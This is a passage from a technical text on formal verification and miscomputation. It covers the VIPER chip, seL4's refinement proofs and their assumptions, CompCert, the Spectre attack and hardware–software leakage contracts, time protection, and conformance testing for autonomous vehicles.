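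This condition is useful in practice because a test bench that converts voltages into numbers is a physical version of the map, and engineers should make sure that it doesn't do any of the computing. But swapping the labels high and low neither creates nor destroys information, so the gate can still be AND or OR under a robust mapping. The stuck accumulator can also still pass if one compares it with an incorrect automaton that matches its behavior.

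Piccinini's earlier *mechanistic account*, developed at length in *Physical Computation* (2015), allows for faults. In his view, a computing system is a mechanism whose *function* is to process certain states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on the material. A stomach has a function but doesn't compute, because the chemistry of food is essential to what it does. The planets don't compute their orbits either, since they follow mathematical laws but have no function. A chip with a stuck bit still has the function of a working chip, so we can call it defective.

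The account leaves the verifier to work out the function in detail. For example, VIPER's general purpose, to be a safe processor, doesn't determine whether it should finish an instruction before responding to a reset. The account also doesn't force a choice between AND and OR. The gate's function is to give a high output exactly when both inputs are high, and an engineer can describe that function with either word.

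Raymond Turner supplies the missing decision by holding that when an artefact does not match its specification, the artefact is at fault. If a data sheet states that high means 1 and that the gate is AND, this agreement, rather than physics, rules out reading the gate as OR. Fixing the specification in advance also answers Putnam's argument about the rock. Someone may declare that a rock is an adder, but if they must write down the encoding before the test, the rock will fail it. Putnam's map worked because he chose it after he knew what the rock had done.

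People can still disagree about which document is the specification, and VIPER's manufacturers seem to have worked from texts that differed from Cohn's. Writing a specification doesn't make a chip obey it, so even on Turner's view all the proving and testing still has to be done. The other accounts help engineers decide what to test for. The engineer fixes the encoding in advance and checks how the device responds across the range of inputs, including inputs that ordinary use may never produce. For a real gate, the encoding also has to state which voltage ranges represent 0 and 1 and how long to wait before reading the output. A voltage between the two ranges represents neither value.

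Once a specification has authority, a device can compute wrongly in more than one way. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argued in 2013 that philosophers had concentrated on malfunction, which is only one type of *miscomputation*. They classified errors by the level of description at which they arise. Their approach gives the following cases for VIPER. The first two actually occurred, though the second never reached the chips.

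| What goes wrong | Example | How one could find or contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omits something people need | The top level has no rule for resets | Review by people who know the purpose |
| A detailed description departs from the specification | The check for illegal instructions examines the previous instruction | Proof |
| The chip departs from the design | The factory leaves a wire unconnected | Tests of each chip |
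| A sound chip fails in use | A transistor wears out | Two chips that halt if their results differ, an arrangement RSRE built into a later version |
| Someone uses the chip outside its assumed conditions | An operator resets it in the middle of an instruction | Operating rules, or a specification that covers the case |

Only the unconnected wire and the worn transistor are malfunctions in the everyday sense. If the faulty check had reached the circuit, VIPER would have accepted some illegal instructions even with every transistor working perfectly. Replacing the chip would not have helped, and neither would running two side by side, since both would have had the same fault and produced matching results.

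## The seL4 kernel and proof by refinement

Nobody finished the chain of proofs from VIPER's specification to its gates. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished such a chain for seL4, an operating system kernel, from an abstract specification down to the C code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the project celebrates 29 July as the day the team removed the last "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step in the proof assistant Isabelle.

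A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may access, and it carries messages between programs. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that they contain thousands of faults, based on the usual rate of one to three per thousand lines.

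A *microkernel* leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program, including file systems, network software and device drivers. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). Its small size made the proof feasible. Heiser, a member of the team, reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

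The team also designed seL4 with the proof in mind. The kernel keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points, so its data doesn't have to be consistent at every step. The programmers also avoided some features of C that are hard to reason about, such as goto statements and calls through function pointers.

### Three descriptions and two theorems

The abstract specification uses sets, lists and trees to describe what each request to the kernel does and leaves some choices open. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures. The designers wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, ran real programs on it in a simulator, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. The C program is a separate, handwritten version that runs fast enough for real use.

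An error in the Haskell translation would do no harm, because the proof concerns the translated text and the C code, and nobody runs the Haskell version in production. But the translation of the C code into Isabelle must be correct, or the theorem would apply to a different program. The team therefore modelled C in great detail, with memory as a function from addresses to bytes.

Call the three versions of the system M_A (abstract), M_E (executable) and M_C (the C code). Klein and colleagues proved the first two of these statements, and the third follows because refinement is transitive:

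```
M_E refines M_A
M_C refines M_E
so  M_C refines M_A
```

Each M includes the kernel and the programs that run on it. In the model, a program may change any memory or register it can reach, at any time and in any way. The theorem therefore covers buggy and malicious programs without describing them.

The method was forward simulation, with one relation between states for each pair of versions. The team also strengthened the usual condition so that the proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour in the C code. (*Undefined behaviour* is the C standard's term for operations, such as reading outside an array, after which a program may do anything.)

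### Choosing the next thread

Scheduling shows what the proofs have to match. A *thread* is one running sequence of instructions, and the scheduler picks which thread gets the processor. Suppose there are three threads, plus an idle thread that runs when there is nothing to do:

```
thread    priority    state
A         200         waiting for a message
B         100         ready to run
C         100         ready to run
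```

The abstract specification of 2009 lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread. Here it allows B, C and idle. The executable specification keeps a queue for each priority and searches from the highest down. Suppose A is still in the queue for 200 and B is at the front of the queue for 100. The search finds A, removes it because it isn't ready, and moves on to B. The abstract specification has no queues, so removing A corresponds to no change in it, and picking B corresponds to one of the three permitted choices.

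A kernel that always picked the idle thread would also satisfy this part of the abstract specification, so the first theorem does not guarantee that urgent threads run first. That guarantee comes from the second theorem, because the executable specification fixes the order of the search.

In the C code, a queue is a chain of records in memory, each with pointers to its neighbours. Klein and colleagues print the function that changes a thread's priority. If B is in a queue and its priority goes from 100 to 150, the function does this:

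```
take B out of the queue for 100
put B into the queue for 150
write 150 into B's own record
```

Between the second and third lines, B is in the queue for 150 while its record still contains 100. The proof has to show that this mismatch does no harm before the third line corrects it. Nothing else can run in between because interrupts are off. The proof also has to show that following the pointers from each queue gives the same list of threads as the executable specification, and that every pointer the function follows leads to a real thread record.

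### Invariants, effort and faults

No part of the kernel may damage the queues, so every other function needs a proof that it leaves them intact. The same goes for each of the more than 150 invariants the team proved. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two objects in memory overlap. The hardest, such as the rule for reusing memory, concern the kernel's own algorithms.

Programs refer to kernel objects through *capabilities*, tokens that name an object and carry the right to use it. The kernel records which capability came from which in a family tree. Before it reuses a block of memory, it must be certain that nothing still refers to an object inside. Searching the whole system would be slow, so seL4 only checks whether the capability for the block has any children in the tree. Two invariants, slightly simplified, show why that is enough:

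```
1. If an object is in use, some capability refers to it.
2. If a capability refers to an object inside a free block,
   it is a descendant of the capability for that block.
```

If a block contains an object in use, then by the first invariant some capability refers to that object, and by the second that capability is a descendant of the block's capability. So a block whose capability has no children contains no objects in use. Checking for children takes one pointer comparison, but the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves both invariants.

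| | Size in Isabelle | Invariants | Proof against the level above | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | about 75 | | 4 person-months to write |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | about 80 | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| C code | 15,000 lines | 0 | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |

About 80 per cent of the effort on the first proof went into invariants, and 20 per cent into showing that the two specifications correspond. The C proof took less effort because it could reuse those invariants. The whole proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

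The first proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of which fixed bugs. Typical bugs were missing checks on a program's requests and side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. Student projects and work on a version for x86 processors then uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the second proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one place the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether an interrupt was waiting. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, but none came from a flawed algorithm, because the first proof had already dealt with the algorithms.

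Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. Adding a system call that ran a fixed sequence of existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use capability changed under 5 per cent of the code, but it broke many invariants and required about a person-year of new proof.

### From C to machine code

A processor runs machine code, so the 2009 theorem relied on GCC to compile the kernel's C code correctly. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and no one has verified it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) mentions a workaround for a version of GCC that miscompiled one of seL4's system calls on RISC-V processors.

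Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed this assumption in 2013 with *translation validation*, which checks a compiler's output without examining the compiler. One of their tools translates the machine code into mathematical functions, using a formal model of the processor's instruction set. Another converts the C code, as modelled in the earlier proof, into the same form. An automatic solver then tries to prove, function by function, that the two versions agree. For instance, if the compiler has turned `x + x` into an instruction that shifts the bits of x one place to the left, the solver has to show that the results are equal for every 32-bit x. Loops also need a proof by induction that links the passes of one version to those of the other.

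The resulting theorem adds a fourth level, M_B for the binary:

```
M_B refines M_C
so  M_B refines M_A
```

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) includes extending verification to binary code among the steps that followed the original proof. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the first such result for a 64-bit architecture. The binary step is a little weaker than the others because it relies on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, that offer less assurance than Isabelle.

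A verified compiler offers a different solution. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote one for C, called CompCert, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Rocq, then known as Coq. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, from 2009, presents the main theorem, *semantic preservation*. It holds for every source program S:

```
if    CompCert turns S into assembly code T without reporting an error
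and   S has no undefined behaviour
then  behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)
```

A program's behaviour here means its sequence of inputs and outputs and whether it terminates. Leroy's team had to prove CompCert's correctness theorem only once, whereas translation validation has to run again each time the kernel or the compiler changes. But a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so users have to learn from experience that CompCert is useful.

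The seL4 proof establishes the second premise, since it shows that the kernel's C code never has undefined behaviour. Compiling seL4 with CompCert is still not enough to join the two theorems, because the projects use different formal models of C, and two refinement proofs can be chained only if they share the middle description. Heiser notes that the meaning of C is ambiguous enough to make this a real problem. Translation validation avoids the mismatch by starting from the model that the kernel proof already uses.

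In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr independently tested CompCert and other C compilers. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

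Testing with Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert only in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the front end that reads the source text. CompCert also produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the PowerPC processor had omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch any violation, which it did. After Leroy's team fixed the reported bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code in the version then under development. Failing to find bugs proves little in general, but the same tests had found bugs in the optimising stages of all the other compilers and none in CompCert's verified optimiser.

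### What the theorem assumes

*Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, explains that each C function in a verified kernel has either a proof or an explicit assumption, unless the kernel never calls it. If anything is missing, the proof fails. The trusted base is therefore a list that anyone can read. The table gives the main items from the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* and their status in 2026.

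| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Removed by translation validation on the architectures it supports |
| The handwritten assembly code is correct, about 340 lines on Arm | Remains; people have reviewed the code by hand |
| The kernel correctly manages the caches and the TLB, the processor's store of recent address translations | Remains |
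| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct starting state | Remains; the team once verified the design of an earlier version |
| The kernel's own view of memory stays stable while it runs | The team proved conditions for this, but Isabelle does not check that the list of conditions is complete |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Remains |
| No device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory | Remains, unless someone verifies the drivers of such devices |

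The proofs also rely on Isabelle and its logic being sound, though the seL4 Foundation thinks the physical assumptions are much more likely to fail. The confidentiality proof further assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the model omits timing channels.

In July 2026 the cache assumption turned out to be false for one request, in which a program asks the kernel to clean a piece of memory out of the cache. On 32-bit Arm processors the kernel did not check whether that memory was still mapped to an address. If it wasn't, the hardware raised a fault inside the kernel and the system crashed. The Foundation rated the problem critical and found it in all previous versions, including verified ones. The release that fixed it also fixed a leak in which one thread could overwrite another's value in a processor register. This leak also affected verified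 configurations, because the proof assumes that the code for switching threads is correct.

The theorem ruled out crashes only if the cache operations were used correctly, so these faults don't contradict it. But anyone who read "the kernel can never crash" without the assumptions would have been wrong for seventeen years. In 2009, Klein and colleagues had suggested adding assertions about correct use of the hardware at the relevant points in the code. An assertion that the memory was still mapped would have been impossible to prove, which would have exposed the missing check.

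The project has since audited the code that the proofs don't cover. That code is a sensible place to look for bugs, because the theorem narrows the search from the whole kernel to a short list of assumptions. The Foundation credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the issues fixed in the next release, seL4 17.0.0.

### What a user can rely on

Within those assumptions, a user can study the abstract specification instead of the C code, because any Hoare triple that holds for the specification also holds for the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists classes of errors that the proofs exclude, such as buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences. Every request to the kernel finishes, whatever arguments a program passes.

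The theorem can't show that the specification is good, so the team then proved that it enforces integrity and confidentiality, which stop a program from changing or learning data, respectively, without permission. Confidentiality is a hyperproperty, which refinement doesn't always preserve, so in 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues removed the open choices that a program could observe. The scheduler had to follow a timetable fixed in advance, whatever the programs were doing. Until 2026 developers had to build a single timetable into the kernel, but Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work, has verified a version that can load new ones while the system runs.

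Each seL4 proof applies only to particular processors and settings. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give a person a verified kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft completed the first correctness proof of the version with stricter control over processor time, for RISC-V only. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The proofs cover one processor core. An extension to several cores, each running its own copy of the kernel, is still in progress. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified settings includes the hardware unit that can restrict which memory a device writes to.

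Bugs have crashed seL4 in configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer dereference that crashed the kernel in an unverified multicore configuration. The proofs rule out such errors in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another crash, caused by faulty bookkeeping for virtual machines in unverified x86 configurations.

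A verified kernel enforces only the permissions that the system's designer grants. Suppose a car runs its brakes and its music player on one processor under seL4. If the designer gives the music player a capability to write to the brake controller's memory, the kernel will correctly allow the writes.

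## Spectre and processors that share a specification

Two chips can implement the same instruction set architecture in different ways. Suppose the first executes one instruction at a time and fetches every value from main memory. The second keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small fast memory, and starts executing instructions before it has determined whether the program needs them. Both chips leave the same values in registers and memory for every program that doesn't read a clock. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can extract secrets from the second chip but not from the first.

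### How Spectre works

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. If the program's next step depends on that value, a fast chip guesses the step from what happened before, saves a copy of its registers and carries on. This is called *speculative execution*. If the guess is wrong, the chip restores the registers and takes the other path, but it does not restore the cache.

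Suppose a program contains these two lines, in which A and B are arrays of bytes:

```
if x < length(A) then
    y := B[A[x] × 256]
```

The first line is a safety check that stops anyone from reading past the end of A. Suppose also that a byte of a password, with the value 83, lies in memory where A[5000] would be if A were that long. An attacker who can choose x proceeds like this:

```
1. Run the code many times with valid x.
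       The chip learns to expect that the check succeeds.
2. Clear length(A) and the whole of B from the cache.
3. Run the code with x = 5000.
       While length(A) is on its way, the chip guesses "yes".
       It reads A[5000] and gets 83.
       It reads B[83 × 256], which brings that part of B into the cache.
4. length(A) arrives, and the chip restores its registers.
5. Time a read of B[0], B[256], B[512] and so on.
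       Only B[83 × 256] is fast.
```

A cache loads memory in blocks of typically 64 or 128 bytes, so the factor 256 ensures that each value of the secret byte brings in a different block. Repeating the attack with other values of x reveals other parts of the program's memory.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based ones from Samsung and Qualcomm. One of their test programs read another program's entire memory, and a script like those in web pages read the memory of the browser running it. A related attack, Meltdown, used instructions that ran before the chip finished checking permissions. It could read the operating system's memory at about 500 kilobytes per second, according to *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025).

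### Why Spectre refuted no proof

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a standard definition of what it means for a simple processor to implement its architecture. An instruction *retires* when its results become final. The definition looks at the chip only at those moments, and only at its registers and memory:

```
visible(chip's states at retirement) = states the architecture prescribes
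```

It also requires that registers and memory change at no other time. Cohn proved this kind of relation for VIPER. The function `visible` discards the cache, the record of past guesses and the number of cycles between retirements.

In the Spectre attack, the read of A[5000] never retires, and the chip restores everything that `visible` keeps. A vulnerable chip can therefore satisfy the definition for every program, and a proof of this would be valid. Kocher and colleagues note that the attack violates the secrecy of memory and registers but not their integrity. The confidentiality proof for seL4 also remains valid, because its assumptions exclude timing channels.

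Walter and colleagues nevertheless call the optimisations behind these attacks "inherently buggy". In Raymond Turner's terms, the dispute is about jurisdiction, because the architecture's description had no jurisdiction over timing. Kocher and colleagues asked for new descriptions from which hardware and software developers could learn what a processor may reveal.

The attacker needs a clock, and many architectures provide an instruction that reads a cycle counter. These architectures don't specify which number the instruction returns, because chips run at different speeds. A chip can therefore return a number that depends on a secret and still conform to the specification.

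### A specification that permits either bit

Such a chip leaks for the same reason as the earlier search program that chose its answer by a digit of a password. In the smallest case, a program holds a secret bit h and publishes a bit v, which the specification allows to be 0 or 1. Writing each possible run as (h, v), one can compare the specification with two programs:

```
specification     (0,0)   (0,1)   (1,0)   (1,1)
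v := 0            (0,0)           (1,0)
v := h            (0,0)                   (1,1)
```

Both programs refine the specification. Under the specification, either output is possible with either secret, so v reveals nothing about h, but the program v := h reveals h completely.

Spectre violates *noninterference*, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for deterministic systems. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on what a public observer sees, so two runs that start with the same public data must look the same to that observer. If v is public and h is secret, the program v := 0 meets this requirement, but v := h does not, because two runs that start with different values of h produce different outputs.

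The specification also fails this test, because its output can vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses a version for such systems called *generalized noninterference*. For any two runs, the system must also have a run that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. The specification has all these combinations, but the program v := h has (0,0) and (1,1) without the required (0,1). Refinement removed that run, and without it the other runs no longer keep the secret.

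Clarkson and Schneider explain the general pattern with sets. Let T be the set of traces of a system and S the set of traces of a refinement of that system, so that S ⊆ T.

```
trace property P: a set of acceptable traces
    T satisfies P if T ⊆ P
    S ⊆ T ⊆ P, so S satisfies P as well

hyperproperty H: a set of acceptable systems, each a set of traces
    T satisfies H if T ∈ H
    S ⊆ T and T ∈ H do not imply S ∈ H
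```

"Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because one can check each run by itself. Noninterference and a limit on the average response time over all runs are hyperproperties. Ordinary refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that still hold no matter which runs are removed.

A specification that passes the pairwise test still passes it after refinement, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that disagrees. So if a specification looks deterministic to the public observer, every refinement of it keeps the secret. The seL4 team relied on this when it fixed the scheduler's timetable. For a processor, the same remedy would require the architecture to fix the number of cycles each instruction takes, and then no faster chip could conform.

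### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Another remedy is to keep the open choices and change the definition of refinement. Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows*, divides a program's variables into visible and hidden ones and adds a *shadow*, H, the set of values that the hidden variable h could still have as far as an observer can tell. Suppose h is 0 or 1 and the observer doesn't know which:

```
before                     H = {0, 1}
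after "v := either bit"    H = {0, 1}
after "v := h"             H = {h}
```

A refinement must not reduce the observer's ignorance, so the second program no longer refines the first. Morgan keeps all the traditional refinements that involve only visible variables, so programmers can simplify code that uses only those variables without first searching the whole program for secrets.

Morgan's approach has to assume that the observer remembers every intermediate value. The program `v := h; v := 0` therefore leaks h, although it ends with v = 0. According to *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement*, when refinement also allows general changes to the representation of data and to what is observed, correct refinements of two consecutive parts may not combine into a correct refinement of the whole. The paper ensures that they do by adding conditions that relate pairs of runs before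 and after each part.

Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed pop-refinement, in which a specification is a set of acceptable programs instead of a set of acceptable behaviours. Each refinement step removes programs from the set, so any property that every program in the set had, including any hyperproperty, still holds for those that remain. But developers must reason about program texts inside the proof assistant.

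### Constant-time code and its compilers

Cryptographers had dealt with timing long before Spectre, by writing *constant-time* code. Reineke lists the usual rules: a program must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or give a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. In effect, the rules add a list of leaks to the abstract description, and the programmer has to keep secrets out of it. The work can be awkward. To choose between a and b according to a secret bit s, one replaces the branch with arithmetic:

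```
branch        if s = 1 then r := a else r := b
arithmetic    r := b + s × (a − b)
```

The arithmetic version is safe only if multiplication always takes the same time. Some chips multiply faster when an operand is zero, and on those the time can reveal that s is 0. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes constant-time multiplication, which some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors don't provide. Spectre undermined the rules more thoroughly, because the rules covered only the instructions that a program officially executes.

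A compiler can also undo the programmer's work by turning the arithmetic back into a branch, since both versions give the same result. CompCert's correctness theorem wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover timing.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) studies compilers that must preserve a chosen class of hyperproperties, even when an attacker links hostile code to the compiled program. The choice of class determines how much freedom the compiler has. "The system has exactly this set of traces" is itself a hyperproperty, so a compiler that must preserve all hyperproperties cannot resolve even a harmless choice that the source program leaves open. It can resolve such choices if it only has to preserve the hyperproperties that still hold when traces are removed. In either case, the theorem again covers timing or leaked addresses only if they are included in the traces of both languages.

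The usual proof methods don't necessarily establish the stronger guarantees. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) showed that forward simulation can fail to preserve some hyperproperties when runs are infinite, and added a condition that forces progress.

### Contracts that state what a chip may leak

A *hardware–software contract* extends the architecture's description with a list of what each instruction may reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, introduced the framework after Spectre to compare proposed defences and to tell programmers what each one guarantees. Reineke's definition compares two runs that start with the same caches and records of past guesses but may differ in their data:

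```
if    the contract lists the same leaks for both runs
then  the attacker observes the same timing in both runs
```

He illustrates it with a chip that divides in 32 cycles, or in one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The chip satisfies a contract under which every division reveals its divisor, but violates one under which division reveals only the number being divided. That second contract lists the same leak for 0 ÷ 0 and 0 ÷ 42, yet the two take different times. A tighter contract than the first reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, so a programmer can divide by a secret that is certain to be larger than 1.

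Contracts divide the proof between the programmer and the chip designer. The programmer shows that changing the secrets never changes the leaks listed in the contract, and the chip designer shows that equal leaks imply equal timing. Together, these proofs establish that changing the secrets never changes the timing, and the programmer doesn't have to study the chip's circuits.

To cover Spectre, a contract must also list leaks from instructions that the chip runs by mistake. One approach assumes that every branch first goes the wrong way, so the contract holds however the chip guesses. In the earlier example, the contract would list the address 83 × 256 in B as a leak, and a tool could then warn the programmer. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) proves this abstraction correct for a toy machine with three instructions and two registers.

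Programmers must avoid everything on the list, and designers can no longer add an optimisation that leaks something new. Walter and colleagues also object to proving security separately from functional correctness. They instead add an instruction to the architecture that tests whether an address is in the cache. It can return yes or no for an address the program is allowed to use, but must return no for any other address, so a chip that brings forbidden memory into its cache can fail ordinary refinement.

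That keeps everything in one specification, but the rule alone doesn't solve the problem of the either-bit program. A chip could use a secret to decide which permitted addresses to cache, and the architecture would still allow every answer. Walter and colleagues use a more elaborate model for Spectre, and both their models cover only leaks through the cache.

### Which designs researchers have checked

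By late 2026 researchers had proved contracts for small open-source processors, but not for the complex chips in ordinary computers. Reineke reports that a tool called LeaVe verified three families of simple cores, and that another, Contract Shadow Logic, verified a simple core that executes instructions out of order. VeloCT scales to BOOM, a much more complex design, but it only finds instructions that are safe to use on secrets, and its results rule out branches and memory access even on public data.

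Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, automated the writing of contracts as well as the proofs. Their tool, LeaSyn, proposes a contract from test runs, then searches for two runs that the contract treats as equal but whose timing differs, and revises the contract if it finds such a pair. Finally, it tries to prove the contract for runs of any length by placing two copies of the circuit side by side, which turns a property of pairs of runs into an ordinary property of one larger circuit.

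LeaSyn produced proved contracts for six designs in less than 48 hours each. Three of them are variants of Ibex, a production-quality core, and run the same instruction set.

| Design | What the contract lists as leaking |
|---|---|
| DarkRISCV (two versions) and Sodor-2 | The path the program takes through its branches and jumps |
| Ibex, small version | Also whether a divisor is zero, whether a memory address is aligned, and when the program uses memory or certain multiplications |
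| Ibex with a one-line cache | Much the same as the small version, plus the full address of every load |
| Ibex with a slower multiplier | The same as the small version, plus the approximate size of one operand in ordinary multiplications |

For five of the designs, more than 99 per cent of the test pairs that the contract distinguished differed in timing. The percentage was lower for the Ibex with a cache, which leaks only whether the program has just used the same address. The researchers had given LeaSyn no way to express that, so the contract lists the whole address.

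These proofs derive the leaks from the instructions the chip retires, not from a separate model of the architecture. Reineke cites a theorem that this is valid if the chip also implements the architecture correctly. The contracts therefore depend on a functional proof like the one attempted for VIPER. According to Lau and colleagues, tools of this type also typically assume no interrupts occur.

Granite closes both gaps for one design, a four-stage processor with branch prediction and interrupts. Lau and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove the processor's correctness and absence of leaks together. An architecture usually doesn't specify exactly when a chip must respond to an interrupt, so a chip that responds immediately only when a secret bit is 1 can still satisfy ordinary refinement. Granite allows any rule for timing the response, as long as the rule uses only public information.

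The proof that timing is independent of secrets uses an imaginary second copy of the processor, with dummy data in place of the secrets. The copy receives only public inputs and the leaks that the contract lists. If its timing always matches the real processor's, that timing cannot reveal anything beyond those inputs and leaks.

The proof exposed a mistake in the contract. On an interrupt, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so a program that stored a secret there could reveal it through the jump. The usual constant-time rules didn't list writes to that register, and Lau and colleagues had to add them before they could complete the proof.

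They then checked a compiled program for the cipher Salsa20 and obtained a single theorem about its timing on the processor, which removes the compiler and the contract from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes a 200-line translator into the hardware language Verilog and a model of memory in which response times may depend on addresses but not on stored data. Nobody has yet proved that a real cache fits that model. The processor supports only a small part of the RISC-V instruction set, and the theorem covers timing in whole cycles but not power consumption.

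For larger designs, researchers mostly rely on testing. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies automatically generated tests to BOOM and Rocket, a simpler core. Commercial designs are secret, so outsiders test finished chips. They run pairs of programs that are equivalent under a contract and look for differences. Reineke reports that this method has found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

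Arm and Intel offer modes in which the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process, and RISC-V has an extension that guarantees this permanently. These guarantees don't exclude variation caused by speculation, and Reineke regards translating them exactly into contracts as an open problem.

### Kernels that control time

An operating system can reduce the damage when a processor leaks information. *Time Protection* (2018) proposes that a kernel should separate programs in time as it already separates them in memory, and tests a version of seL4 that does this on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel gives groups of programs separate parts of the shared cache. It also clears hardware state that the groups must take turns using, and makes each switch between groups take a fixed time.

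Proving that this works requires additions to the abstract description. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a contract that lets the kernel divide or reset any hardware state through which one program could affect another's speed. Buckley (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, formalised the kernel and hardware mechanisms in a form that connects to the existing seL4 proofs. Time protection reduces performance somewhat, and a kernel can't clear state for which the chip provides no reset. Separating hardware state also doesn't help a program that responds more slowly when a secret bit is 1.

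### Sameness and the observer

As with the two drinks machines, whether two chips behave the same depends on what one observes. Let O be the part of a run that an observer can see:

```
A and B are the same for O  if, for every program p,
    O(A running p) = O(B running p)
```

The three versions of Ibex are the same if O contains only the results of instructions, but they differ if O also contains the times at which instructions retire. An observer who measures power might distinguish chips with identical timing, and Reineke describes a separate proof about Ibex for that case. The choice of what to include in O also arises for neural networks that compute the same function by different internal mechanisms.

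Including everything in O would not solve the problem, because hardly any two physical chips would then be the same, and an architecture that required them to be the same would rule out every improvement. Morgan describes the choice of what to observe as a trade-off, in which people waste years on a needlessly complex set of observations but could die if the set is too simple.

Secrecy requires that two runs with different secrets look the same on a given chip. A slow chip and a fast one can therefore both protect the same program, provided that neither leaks anything that depends on a secret in that program. The useful comparison for a buyer replacing one chip with another is between their contracts. A program that is safe on the Ibex with the slower multiplier is also safe on the small version, which leaks less. But a program that multiplies secret numbers can be safe on the small version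 and unsafe on the one with the slower multiplier, even though both chips compute every product correctly.

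## Autonomous vehicles and conformance to a model

Digital circuits tolerate small physical variations because they read every voltage within a certain range as 1. A car's position and speed vary continuously, with no such ranges, and a wet road or a worn brake pad changes how far the car travels before it stops.

Suppose a model of an automatic braking system assumes that the car slows at 5 m/s², while the real car manages only 4.5 m/s². With constant deceleration b, a car travelling at speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. From 20 m/s this gives:

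```
model    20² / (2 × 5.0) = 40 m
car      20² / (2 × 4.5) ≈ 44.4 m
```

A proof that the model stops before an obstacle 42 metres away can be valid even if the car hits the obstacle. Engineers need a relation between the model and the car that allows some difference but still lets them apply the model's safety results to the car. No car would meet a requirement to match the model exactly, because even the same car rarely stops in exactly the same distance twice.

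### Testing a black box

The messages that a braking computer sends are still discrete, so we can compare them exactly with a model's. In *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, Tretmans (1996) developed a theory of such comparisons, with communication protocols in mind. The implementation is a physical device that the tester can observe only from outside, and Tretmans wrote that such devices are "in principle, not amenable to formal reasoning".

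His theory therefore starts from an assumption called the *test hypothesis*: some formal model behaves as the device does, although nobody knows which one. Testing then gathers evidence about the unknown model. For devices with inputs and outputs, the usual standard is Tretmans's relation *ioco*, short for input–output conformance. Let i be the unknown model of the device and s the specification:

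```
i ioco s   if, for every trace σ of s,
    out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)
```

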